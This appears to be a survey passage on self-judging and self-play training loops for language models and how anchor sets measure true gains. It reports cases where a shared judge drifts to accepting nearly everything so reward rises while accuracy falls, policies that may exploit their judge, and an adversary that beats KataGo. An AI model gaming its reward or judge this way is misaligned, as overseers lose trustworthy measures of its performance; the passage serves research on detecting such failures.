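Sharpening can lower accuracy if training continues long enough. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model trained on its own majority votes converges to its initial majority answer if the majority never changes and each update makes that answer more common. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement. With majority voting, accuracy at first matched that of a run trained on correct answers, but later fell while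 the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards failed by making answers too short or repetitive.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. On two it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and on one it did the reverse.

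Training on one question can still help with another. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The exact formula for sharpening does not predict this, because it treats each question separately, while a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. But these were the same two problems whose answers had become correct when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them.

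## When the judge changes from round to round

When each round's judge is the previous round's model, the judge changes as the model is trained. It can become more lenient, which raises scores with no improvement in the answers. It can also become better at telling good answers from bad, which lets later rounds produce true gains that the old judge would have missed. Developers who see only a rising score cannot tell which has happened.

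### Rescoring the same answers

One way to find out is to have the new judge score answers that the old judge has already scored. Suppose developers save 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from an earlier policy. The table shows the old judge's verdicts on them and those of three possible successors:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Difference in acceptance |
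|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 40 points |
| More lenient | 95% | 65% | 0.80 | 30 points |
| Better at catching errors | 80% | 10% | 0.45 | 70 points |
| Better at recognizing correct answers | 100% | 40% | 0.70 | 60 points |

The saved answers don't change, so a rise in their pass rate must come from a change in the judge. The judge could have become more lenient or better at recognizing correct answers, so the developers also need to know which saved answers are correct. The last column matters most for training because it shows how much more reward a correct answer gets than a wrong one, on average.

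A chart of training reward, unlike the measured gain, includes the effect of changing judges. The reward at the end of round t is J_t(π_t), and by the end of the next round it has changed by

J_(t+1)(π_(t+1)) − J_t(π_t) = [J_(t+1)(π_t) − J_t(π_t)] + M_(t+1).

The bracketed term is the change in score when a new judge grades the same policy's answers. If the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.82, but the new judge gives the old policy 0.80, then only 0.02 of the rise is measured gain.

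Leniency does not always harm training. Many algorithms compare answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. But a judge that can only accept or reject cannot raise the score of an answer it already accepts. Once it accepts every answer, they all earn the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from.

### A judge that learned to say yes

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to follow instructions and to judge whether it had followed them. They started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. A typical request might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A DeepSeek model had turned each request into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The model in training wrote several responses to each request, answered every checklist question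 about each response, and earned more reward for responses that met more of the requirements.

Dash and colleagues measured true performance on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check. The model's score fell from 73.9 percent to 55.1 percent after 400 training steps without safeguards, although its reward had improved. The researchers call this always-yes collapse, because the judge comes to answer yes to nearly every question about nearly every response.

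They give two causes. First, the judge shares the policy's biases, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the responses the policy produces most easily. Second, the judge and the policy share weights, so training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, and the training objective doesn't favor improving the responses instead.

A judge that always answers yes provides no signal, which by itself would leave accuracy unchanged. Since accuracy fell by 19 points, the updates must also have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, perhaps because each change to the judge altered the weights used to generate responses.

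Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge did not cause this harm, but it did not help either. The policy trained on its verdicts scored 73.8 percent after 200 steps.

### What the stabilizers recovered

Dash and colleagues then tried to keep the shared judge from drifting. To reduce noise, they had the model vote three or eight times on each checklist question. They also trained it as a judge on "gold" examples, whose correct verdicts they already knew. In some runs they added replay examples, which were recent responses labeled by the model's own votes. A requirement counted as met if at least 75 percent of the votes were yes and as unmet if at most 37.5 percent were. They left out anything in between.

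They also penalized yes votes on any response that had failed at least one requirement according to the model's votes. This discourages leniency but also some correct verdicts, since a response that fails one requirement may meet all the others. That may be why a weaker penalty worked better.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Shared, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
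| Frozen starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Shared, gold examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Shared, gold examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Shared, gold and replay examples, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| Shared, gold and replay examples, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-checking program | 200 | 87.2% |

With all the safeguards, the model gained 3.1 points instead of losing 19. But the stabilized runs lasted only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only delay it. Differences of about a point between the stabilized runs could easily be due to chance on a test of this size.

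The two GPT-OSS models, open models from OpenAI, were far more useful as judges. Even so, the researchers found that GPT-OSS-20B accepted about 28 percent of the requirements that the starting model's responses missed, compared with 87 percent of those they met. A response therefore still earned clearly more for meeting a requirement than for missing it.

Outside information entered the self-judging loop through the gold labels and the checklists written by a stronger model. When the starting model wrote the checklists instead, the score with GPT-OSS-20B as judge fell from 82.4 to 75.1 percent.

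### Early evidence that the judge can improve

The best-known case for a judge that improves along with its policy is a 2024 experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging derived from human rankings. In each of two further rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

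GPT-4 judged the final comparisons, so the models did not grade themselves. On 256 prompts, the second model beat the first 55.5 percent of the time and lost 11.7 percent, with the rest tied. The third beat the second 47.7 percent of the time and lost 12.5 percent. The authors compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too found that later models had a larger advantage over a baseline.

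Part of that advantage may come from length. The average answer length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over the three models, and judges often favor longer answers, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The model did not improve on any of five tests with answer keys. Between the first model and the third, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5 to 31.9 percent on factual questions. It also fell on two other tests and was unchanged on the fifth. The training was aimed at following instructions, so the gains there may still be real, but they did not extend to these tests.

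To test the judge, the researchers had each model rank the same set of answers that people had already ranked. Agreement with the human order rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 percent, which is good evidence that the judge did not get worse. But the improvement is small, and a test of rankings cannot detect a judge that raises every score equally. Training on human-derived judging examples had earlier raised agreement by 13.6 points, from 65.1 percent, while the two rounds of self-judging added 3.

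Two other models supplied more outside information during training. A separate Llama model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared outputs from different checkpoints so that the researchers could decide when to stop.

### Comparing the old judge's rankings with the new one's

In smaller models, the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) suspected in *CREAM* that the judge's biases were accumulating. When two answers are about equally good, the judge must still pick one, and the model is then trained as if that arbitrary pick were really better.

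Their remedy has both the current judge and the previous round's judge rank the same new answers. These judges do not write verdicts, which 7-billion-parameter models do poorly. They score an answer by how much more likely it is under the trained model than under a reference model. If C is the consistency between the two rankings, the training loss for a pair of answers is

C × (loss if the preferred answer is better) + (1 − C) × (loss if the other answer is better).

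With C = 1 this is ordinary training, and with C = 0.5 the model learns no preference between the two. Wang and colleagues report that the method made the judge's rankings more consistent and improved benchmark performance.

The comparison requires few resources and no new labels, but the method trains the model at full strength on any mistake that successive judges share. It also cannot detect a judge that has become uniformly more lenient, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

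### Freezing each policy as the next judge

A loop almost identical in form to the basic scheme produced a clearer true gain. In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to find places in aerial images that suit a request, such as a site for resettling earthquake victims. The policy draws a box on the image, and a program cuts out the box with a small margin around it. A frozen copy of the previous round's policy then estimates the probability that the cutout satisfies the request. The reward is that probability minus a penalty if the box is too large.

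The researchers tested each policy against regions that people had marked. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the marked region was at least half of the total area the two covered. Accuracy on the test set rose from 63.2 percent after the first round to 71.3 percent after the sixth. The original Qwen model scored 48.1 percent, and a comparison model trained on human-marked regions scored 68.1 percent.

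Gains nearly stopped by the sixth round, when accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers doubled the pool of questions at each step, and accuracy kept rising. They concluded that the plateau came mainly from the limited data.

The policy improved most on qualities visible to its judge. It scored 61.7 on a measure of how closely the boxes fit the marked regions, while the rival scored 69.3. A judge given only a cutout can recognize the right place, but it has little basis for deciding exactly where the edges should be.

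Yao and colleagues argue that the loop works because judging is easier than answering. They report that the original model found the right region 43.9 percent of the time on their validation set but was 66.7 percent accurate as a judge. The second figure is the average probability of a yes when the judge is shown a correct region, so a judge that always answered yes would score 100 percent. They have more convincing evidence from another test, in which the judge's probability of answering yes was 86 percent for correct regions, 35 percent for shifted boxes and 9 percent for areas with no suitable target.

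The reward used no human-marked regions, but the loop had other outside help. An external model judged the training run that produced the initial policy. The researchers also added the size penalty because the judge alone favored oversized boxes. Without the penalty, the final accuracy was only 65.9 percent. Human labels may also have influenced the design, since the researchers' final version uses the margin that scored best among those they tried.

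### When freezing the judge hurts

Freezing the judge protected the loop in the experiments by Chen and Pan and by Zhu and colleagues, but Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*.

Their method adds a judge to TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority votes. How it uses the judge depends on how strong the majority is:

- If at least 60 percent of the answers agree, the majority answer trains both the policy and the judge.
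- If fewer than 40 percent agree, the judge checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. The most common candidate that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label. If none passes, the model skips the question.
- Between these limits, the majority answer trains the policy without any judging.

The policy and judge share weights. When the model trains as a judge, it loses more reward for accepting an answer that differs from the label than for rejecting one that matches it.

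With Qwen3-4B-Base, the full method scored 18.2 percent on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With the judge frozen at the starting model, it scored 9.8 percent, only 2 points above the untrained model. Freezing the judge also lowered the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 47.0 to 28.8 percent, below the untrained model's 31.6. Scores on the other four benchmarks in the comparison were lower with the frozen judge too. The frozen judge's error rate rose above 35 percent as the policy changed, while the updated judge's error rate fell.

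CoVerRL, which also trains the judge on majority labels, likewise did better than a version with a frozen judge. These methods give the judge its own training target, which requires it to reject some answers. In Soft-SVeRL without safeguards, the judge's only standard was the reward it was inflating.

Two details limit what the ablation shows. The frozen judge was a base model with no instruction training, and some of its errors were failures to give a verdict in the required format. It also stayed frozen for the whole run, so the result is evidence against never updating the judge, but not against freezing a new one each round, as RemoteZero does.

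Li, Shan and colleagues used no correct answers in training, only the questions. Like CoVerRL, the method depends on most majorities being right.

Sharing weights can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models that were trained only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter. Training that makes the judge more accurate can therefore improve the policy directly.

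### A judge that people recalibrate

The VeriFine system lets people correct the judge when progress slows. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, used VeriFine to train an 8-billion-parameter driving model that explains what it sees and plans a path. The judge was at first Claude Opus 5 with a scoring guide. People and AI agents revised the guide together. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the resulting scores cheaply enough for reinforcement learning.

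They scored every round's policy with a fixed evaluator, which compares the model's reasoning with reasoning annotated by people, and with the final judge, which had also supplied the reward in the third round. They also measured the average distance between the planned path and the path a human driver had taken. This distance was never part of the reward.

| Policy | Fixed evaluator | Final judge | Average path error |
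|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.56 | 68.05 | 2.139 m |
| Round 1 | 67.30 | 77.51 | 2.177 m |
| Round 2 | 70.59 | 79.61 | 2.139 m |
| Round 3 | 71.61 | 83.13 | 2.117 m |

The 11-point rise on the fixed evaluator is good evidence that reasoning truly improved, because that evaluator's scores correlated at 0.82 with human scores on separate test cases. Each round's policy also started from the same base model and had the same amount of training, so the later policies were better only because of the judge and the training examples it helped select. The driving itself improved little, with path error falling by only 1 percent.

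In the third round, the policy gained 3.5 points according to the final judge and 1.0 according to the fixed evaluator. The researchers say the final judge shows larger gains because it gives credit for sensible plans that differ from what the human driver did. Another possibility is that the policy exploited the final judge, which it trained against in round 3. The two scales may also not be equivalent, so the difference in gains alone cannot show which explanation is right.

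The fixed evaluator was not fully independent of the loop, because the researchers used it on a separate set of examples to decide when the judge needed more human help. It did not supply the reward in these three rounds.

The judge needed human corrections to stay useful. The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on test cases from its own round, but at only 0.07 on the harder cases people examined later. After recalibration, the correlation on the harder cases was 0.74. Developers who rescore only an old set of answers could therefore miss a judge's failure on new kinds of answers, so they need to add recent answers to the set.

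Outside information entered this loop in several places. People scored 433 ordinary and 179 difficult driving scenarios for the recalibrations, and the fixed evaluator used their annotated reasoning. The smaller judge learned to judge from Claude Opus 5.

### A judge that learns from reference solutions

Developers can also improve a judge with solutions they already have. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studied a process in which one model solves a problem, a verifier criticizes the solution, and the first model revises it. With an untrained verifier, scores rose over successive revisions while accuracy stalled.

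A model that cannot find an error by itself can often find it when given a correct solution. The researchers therefore gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained another copy to produce the same feedback without seeing that solution. At the same acceptance rate, solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained one.

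They then froze this verifier and used its feedback while training the solver. The reward came from an answer key, so a lenient verifier could not inflate it. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and more of it did not help. With the verifier's feedback during training, the solver's accuracy without feedback at test time rose from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the hardest problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on a somewhat easier set.

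The solver achieved most of this gain even when it criticized its own work instead of using the trained verifier. Averaged over the two sets, its accuracy rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent with self-criticism and to 31.2 percent with the trained verifier. The difference was larger when the solver could also use feedback at test time. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 39.4 percent with self-criticism and 43.3 percent with the trained verifier. The self-criticism run used no reference solutions, but its reward still depended on known final answers. Both results come from a single iteration, so they don't show how the method would perform over many.

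### Fresh labels in every round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from all of these loops when developers collect new human labels in each round. The judge still changes, but it learns from those labels instead of from the previous policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, standing in for people, chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and then trained a policy against it. They measured true improvement by the gold model's scores on other instructions.

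In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed as training moved it far from its starting point. In later rounds, if the policy restarted from the original model each time, its gold score stayed positive even at the same distance. The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

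Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, although each round added data and so increased the compute needed to train the reward model. Some of the benefit probably came from having more labels. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than in the first round, so having labels for the kinds of answers the policy was now producing must have helped too. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was no better than using the newest one, except with larger reward models.

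Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from overoptimization. In one such setup, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had new labels. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model it had started from worked better than continuing, but the most damaged runs still did not recover. However, restarting also discards any useful training from the previous round.

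Fresh labels from a gold model stop errors from passing from one judge to the next. If a reward model mistakenly favors long answers, the policy writes longer ones, and the gold model then marks the bad long answers as worse. The next reward model is trained on those corrections. In a self-judging loop, the policy that learned to write long answers becomes the next judge, and there are no outside labels to correct it.

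The gold model makes this contrast clearer than it would be in practice. It both provides the labels and defines the truth, so its labels are correct by definition. Human labelers disagree and can share a policy's mistakes, and retraining the judge, however often, would not remove an error they make in every round.

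## Beating the previous model without getting better overall

Some training loops score a new policy by comparing its answers with those of the policy it replaces. Even if every verdict is correct, each policy can beat the one before it without the policies getting better overall, because "beats" need not be transitive. In rock–paper–scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

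Suppose model B beats model A in 60 percent of comparisons, and model C, trained from B, beats B in 60 percent. Developers often convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If B beats A 60 percent of the time, and C beats B 60 percent of the time, each winner leads by about 70 Elo points. Adding the two leads puts C 140 points ahead of A, which implies that C would beat A 69 percent of the time. But A may beat C 60 percent of the time, which puts C 70 points behind. The total is then wrong by 210 points, although the results of both rounds are correct.

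This can happen if the models are good at different things. In the table, a higher number means better answers:

| Kind of question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Writing | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B is better than A at code and mathematics, C is better than B at code and writing, and A is better than C at mathematics and writing. If the three kinds of task are equally common and the model that is better at a task gives the better answer 80 percent of the time, then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C at the same rate of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2, or 60 percent. All three models have the same average quality.

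A policy can also win every round while getting worse, because a win rate ignores the size of each win. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of question, and a policy improves by 1 point on two of them but gets 10 points worse on the third. It is better than its predecessor on two thirds of the questions, but its average quality has dropped by 2.7 points. If a different kind suffers in each of three rounds, the final policy is 8 points worse than the original on every kind. This loss shows up in true regret against the last policy but not in the win rates.

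### Local, historical and global progress

Researchers who evolve programs by making them compete met this problem long before language models. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a thesis on artificial evolution, distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used to compare new individuals with their ancestors:

- **Local progress:** the new individuals do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
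- **Historical progress:** they do better against all the opponents met so far.
- **Global progress:** they do better against all possible opponents.

In each case, new individuals and ancestors face the same opponents, and a direct match between them doesn't establish which is better. Miconi gives the example of an individual that beats everyone except one opponent, which loses to everyone else. Judging the two only by their direct match would rank the weaker player higher.

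Beating the previous policy is local progress against a single opponent. π_(t−1) would win half its comparisons with a copy of itself, so if π_t wins 60 percent of its comparisons with π_(t−1), it does better against that opponent than π_(t−1) would. Developers usually want global progress across all possible opponents, but they can't measure it directly because they can't test a policy against every one.

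An archive of past opponents can enforce historical progress, since each new individual must also do well against the old ones. Miconi describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predator and prey robots competed against all the earlier champions of the other side. They became better at defeating old opponents than robots evolved without an archive, but in some conditions they lost to those robots in direct contests. As an archive grows, each new champion makes up a smaller part of it, so the challenge changes less. The robots had probably adapted too closely to a limited set of opponents.

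### Testing against ancestors

In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a way to look for historical progress in their work on evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the best individual from each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. A grid shows the results, shaded by the size of each victory. With steady progress, the victories grow as the opponents get older. With regular cycling, the grid has diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones.

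In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004), Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. They also evolved rock–paper–scissors players and found that irregular cycling and random drift can each produce this patchwork, so the grid alone can't distinguish the two.

The test also can't establish global progress, because all the opponents come from the same run. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon therefore recommend adding opponents from independent runs. They also tested only every tenth generation, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. The number of contests is less of a problem for a language model trained over a few rounds, since ten saved policies make only 45 pairs.

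### Training methods that produced global progress

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. Predators scored higher the sooner they caught their prey, and prey scored higher the longer they escaped. Each population had 80 members, but only ten at a time adapted, against ten opponents. After 100 generations, the researchers tested them against all 80 opponents and kept the best performers. This removed robots that had improved against their ten training opponents but got worse against the others.

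To look for global progress, the researchers tested robots from earlier generations against opponents from generation 150,000, which the earlier robots had never met. By this test, predators kept improving until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. The researchers found no evidence of historical or global progress with a plain method, in which every robot trained against all 80 opponents. The plain method used more opponents at once, so the progress probably came from holding some of them back. However, results against the held-back opponents decided which robots survived, so those opponents were not an anchor.

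*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares this method with three that use archives, giving each the same amount of computation. The researchers ran each method ten times and tested the best predator and prey from each run against the 40 best opponents from all the runs:

| Source of training opponents | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of all earlier champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
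| Archive with weaker opponents removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Current opponents, with some held back | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods eventually produced global progress, but only the one with held-back opponents improved in every phase of training. Sharing an archive among ten populations worked better than the basic archive, probably because it made the opponents more varied. Removing weaker opponents made no statistically significant difference.

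Archives did better here than in Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, possibly because the newer training algorithm carries some of its earlier direction into each update, which may preserve skills against old opponents. Even the best method produced a champion predator that was strong against most prey but spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth. The evidence comes from one laboratory and one kind of contest, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

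### How yeast lost to its ancestor

Selection can also remove an ability that no current rival tests. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied yeast that had evolved for 1,000 generations, using samples frozen along the way. In one population, yeast from generation 335 were 3.8 percent fitter than the original strain, and yeast from generation 1,000 were 1.2 percent fitter than those from generation 335. The latest yeast should have been about 5 percent fitter than the original, but they often lost to it.

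The original yeast carried a virus that produced a toxin and protected its host against it. By generation 335 the virus no longer produced the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer protected its host. Losing this protection did no harm while no neighboring yeast made the toxin, but it left the latest yeast vulnerable to their ancestor's toxin. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the original yeast, the latest yeast were 4.3 percent fitter than the original.

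Such reversals seem to be rare. The researchers knew of no other confirmed case along a direct line of descent, although about a tenth of 142 populations lost both the toxin and the protection, so others might also lose to the original strain.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

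The adversary beats KataGo, which beats strong human players, but it is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the adversary's strategy and used it to defeat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's progress against ordinary opponents was real and very large. Matches against its earlier versions would probably not have revealed the weakness, because those versions didn't try to exploit it. The researchers found it by training an adversary to exploit KataGo. The adversary had an advantage because it could query KataGo's network to predict its moves.

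*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. In one, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, the program also trained on positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary beat a later version in 91 percent of games with a different trick, which got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. That trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, but another adversary, which again used ring-shaped groups, won 56 percent of games against a still later version even when that version searched very deeply.

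For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries and lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. They then used less than 5 percent of the final defender's training compute to train a new adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81 percent of games against the final defender.

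The defender had therefore made historical progress, but much less global progress. Some of its improvement carried over. The new adversary won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched eight times as deeply. The last adversary in the series, which had more training, still won 42 percent when the defender searched much more deeply.

The third defense was a different type of neural network, trained from scratch by self-play. It lost 78 percent of games to an adversary using the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to push a program into unfamiliar positions.

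### Language models trained against their predecessors

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, in which the previous policy, π_(t−1), is the opponent but human-written answers set the target. In each round, π_(t−1) answers questions that already have human answers. Training then makes the human answers more likely relative to the ones π_(t−1) wrote. In theory, the process ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Because the target never changes, SPIN is less prone to cycling than self-play in Go.

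Chen and colleagues tested each version of a 7-billion-parameter model on a widely used set of outside benchmarks. Its average score rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains of more than 10 points on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA. Further training on the human answers alone brought no such improvement. These benchmarks score every version on the same scale rather than against the previous policy, so intransitivity can't explain the gains.

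The human answers also limit how much SPIN can improve a model. Its training objective depends on the difference in reward between the human answer and the previous policy's answer. If the two answers are identical, the difference is zero whatever the new policy does, so the objective can't guide training, which can become unstable. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), and *SPACE* (2025) identify this problem.

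The first of these papers proposes T-SPIN, which adds answers from the starting model, π_0. Training teaches the new policy to prefer human answers to π_(t−1)'s, and π_(t−1)'s answers to π_0's. T-SPIN was more stable than SPIN and did better on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. But the method assumes that π_(t−1) is better than π_0 and includes no test of this. If a round made the answers worse than π_0's, the second preference would still favor them.

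*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) deals with intransitive preferences more directly. It studies Direct Nash Optimization, which aims for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the earlier example, picking model A, B or C at random for each question achieves this. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, adjusted for answer length.

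GPT-4o was the opponent in every round, so the rise in win rate is better evidence of improvement than a series of wins over the previous round's policy. Training also used pairs of answers from earlier rounds, much like an archive. In a separate set of runs, removing either those pairs or the reference answers lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

Scores from self-play can also overstate how well a model does with people. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes GPT-3.5 models that trained by negotiating with copies of themselves. They learned the rules and reached agreement more often, with copies and with people. Among games that ended in agreement, scores with copies seemed to rise, but that improvement did not carry over to people.

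Self-play can still produce gains that generalize beyond the opponents used in training. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained against attackers that kept adapting became more robust on held-out tests than models trained against frozen attackers.

### When one scale of skill is enough

Intransitivity is impossible if every answer is simply right or wrong, the judge is accurate and all the models answer the same questions. Counting ties as half a win,

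B's win rate over A = 1/2 + (B's accuracy − A's accuracy)/2.

In mathematics and other tasks with definite answers, two models tie when both are right or both are wrong, so the result depends only on the difference in their accuracy. If A, B and C are right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, and a tie counts as half a win, B scores 55 percent against A, C scores 55 percent against B, and C scores 60 percent against A. The main worry in these tasks is therefore the judge's errors.

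Skill at a task can be measured on a single scale even when developers train systems by competition. Miconi's example is sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Researchers evolved them against increasingly hard test cases because this worked better than ordinary evolution, but they could still rank every network by a fixed measure.

Whether past versions help in training also depends on the task. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of a policy's earlier versions to stabilize self-play, then trains a fresh opponent to exploit the final policy. The average helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a game without cycles, plain self-play produced the policy hardest to exploit, and the fresh opponent won only 25 percent of games against it.

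For essays or advice, developers can test whether a single scale fits by comparing versions several rounds apart. In the Elo example, a single scale predicts that C will beat A 69 percent of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a true win rate of 40 percent would be easy to distinguish from the prediction.

A good fit does not rule out weaknesses that none of the tested versions exploit. KataGo lost to an adversary that could not beat an amateur. Wang, Gleave and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, but this may hold only for players who are trying to play well.

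## How independent checks reveal the true gain

To measure true gain, developers need an anchor, a set of questions whose trusted answers stay hidden from both training and the judge. Each round, they have the old and new policies answer these questions, grade both against the trusted answers, and subtract the old policy's accuracy from the new one's. If they also have the round's judge grade the policies' answers, they get the measured gain, and the difference between the two gains is the change in the judge's error. Zhou used a hidden answer key in this way.

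### How many labeled items a round needs

Suppose the anchor has 1,000 items. The new policy gets 60 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 40 wrong that the old one got right. The estimated gain is 20 items, or 2 percentage points. The other 900 items cancel out, because both policies were right on them or both were wrong. If d is the share of items on which only one policy is right and n is the number of items, then

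standard error of the gain ≈ √(d/n).

Here that is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. A 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 2 points either way, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from 0 to 4 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain, developers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors, according to the formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). With d at 10 percent:

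| Labeled items | Margin either way | Gain detected 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| 16,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

Many single-round gains are too small to detect with 1,000 test items. In the last round of RemoteZero, for example, accuracy rose by 0.5 points. The total gain over several rounds is easier to detect. If a policy gains 1 point a round for ten rounds, and exactly one of π_0 and π_10 is correct on 30 percent of items, the total gain is 10 points with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Developers should therefore keep π_0 and test it alongside the latest two policies.

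Testing both policies on the same items makes the margin of error much smaller. If each policy is right about 80 percent of the time and developers test them on separate sets of 1,000 items, the margin grows from 2.0 to 3.5 points.

Language models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that on MATH500 this variation typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions. Developers can reduce this noise without buying more labels by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the results. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

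### Using the judge to save labels

With an answer key, grading another policy takes almost no work. If people have to grade each answer, however, every round needs new labels, though the judge can reduce how many are needed.

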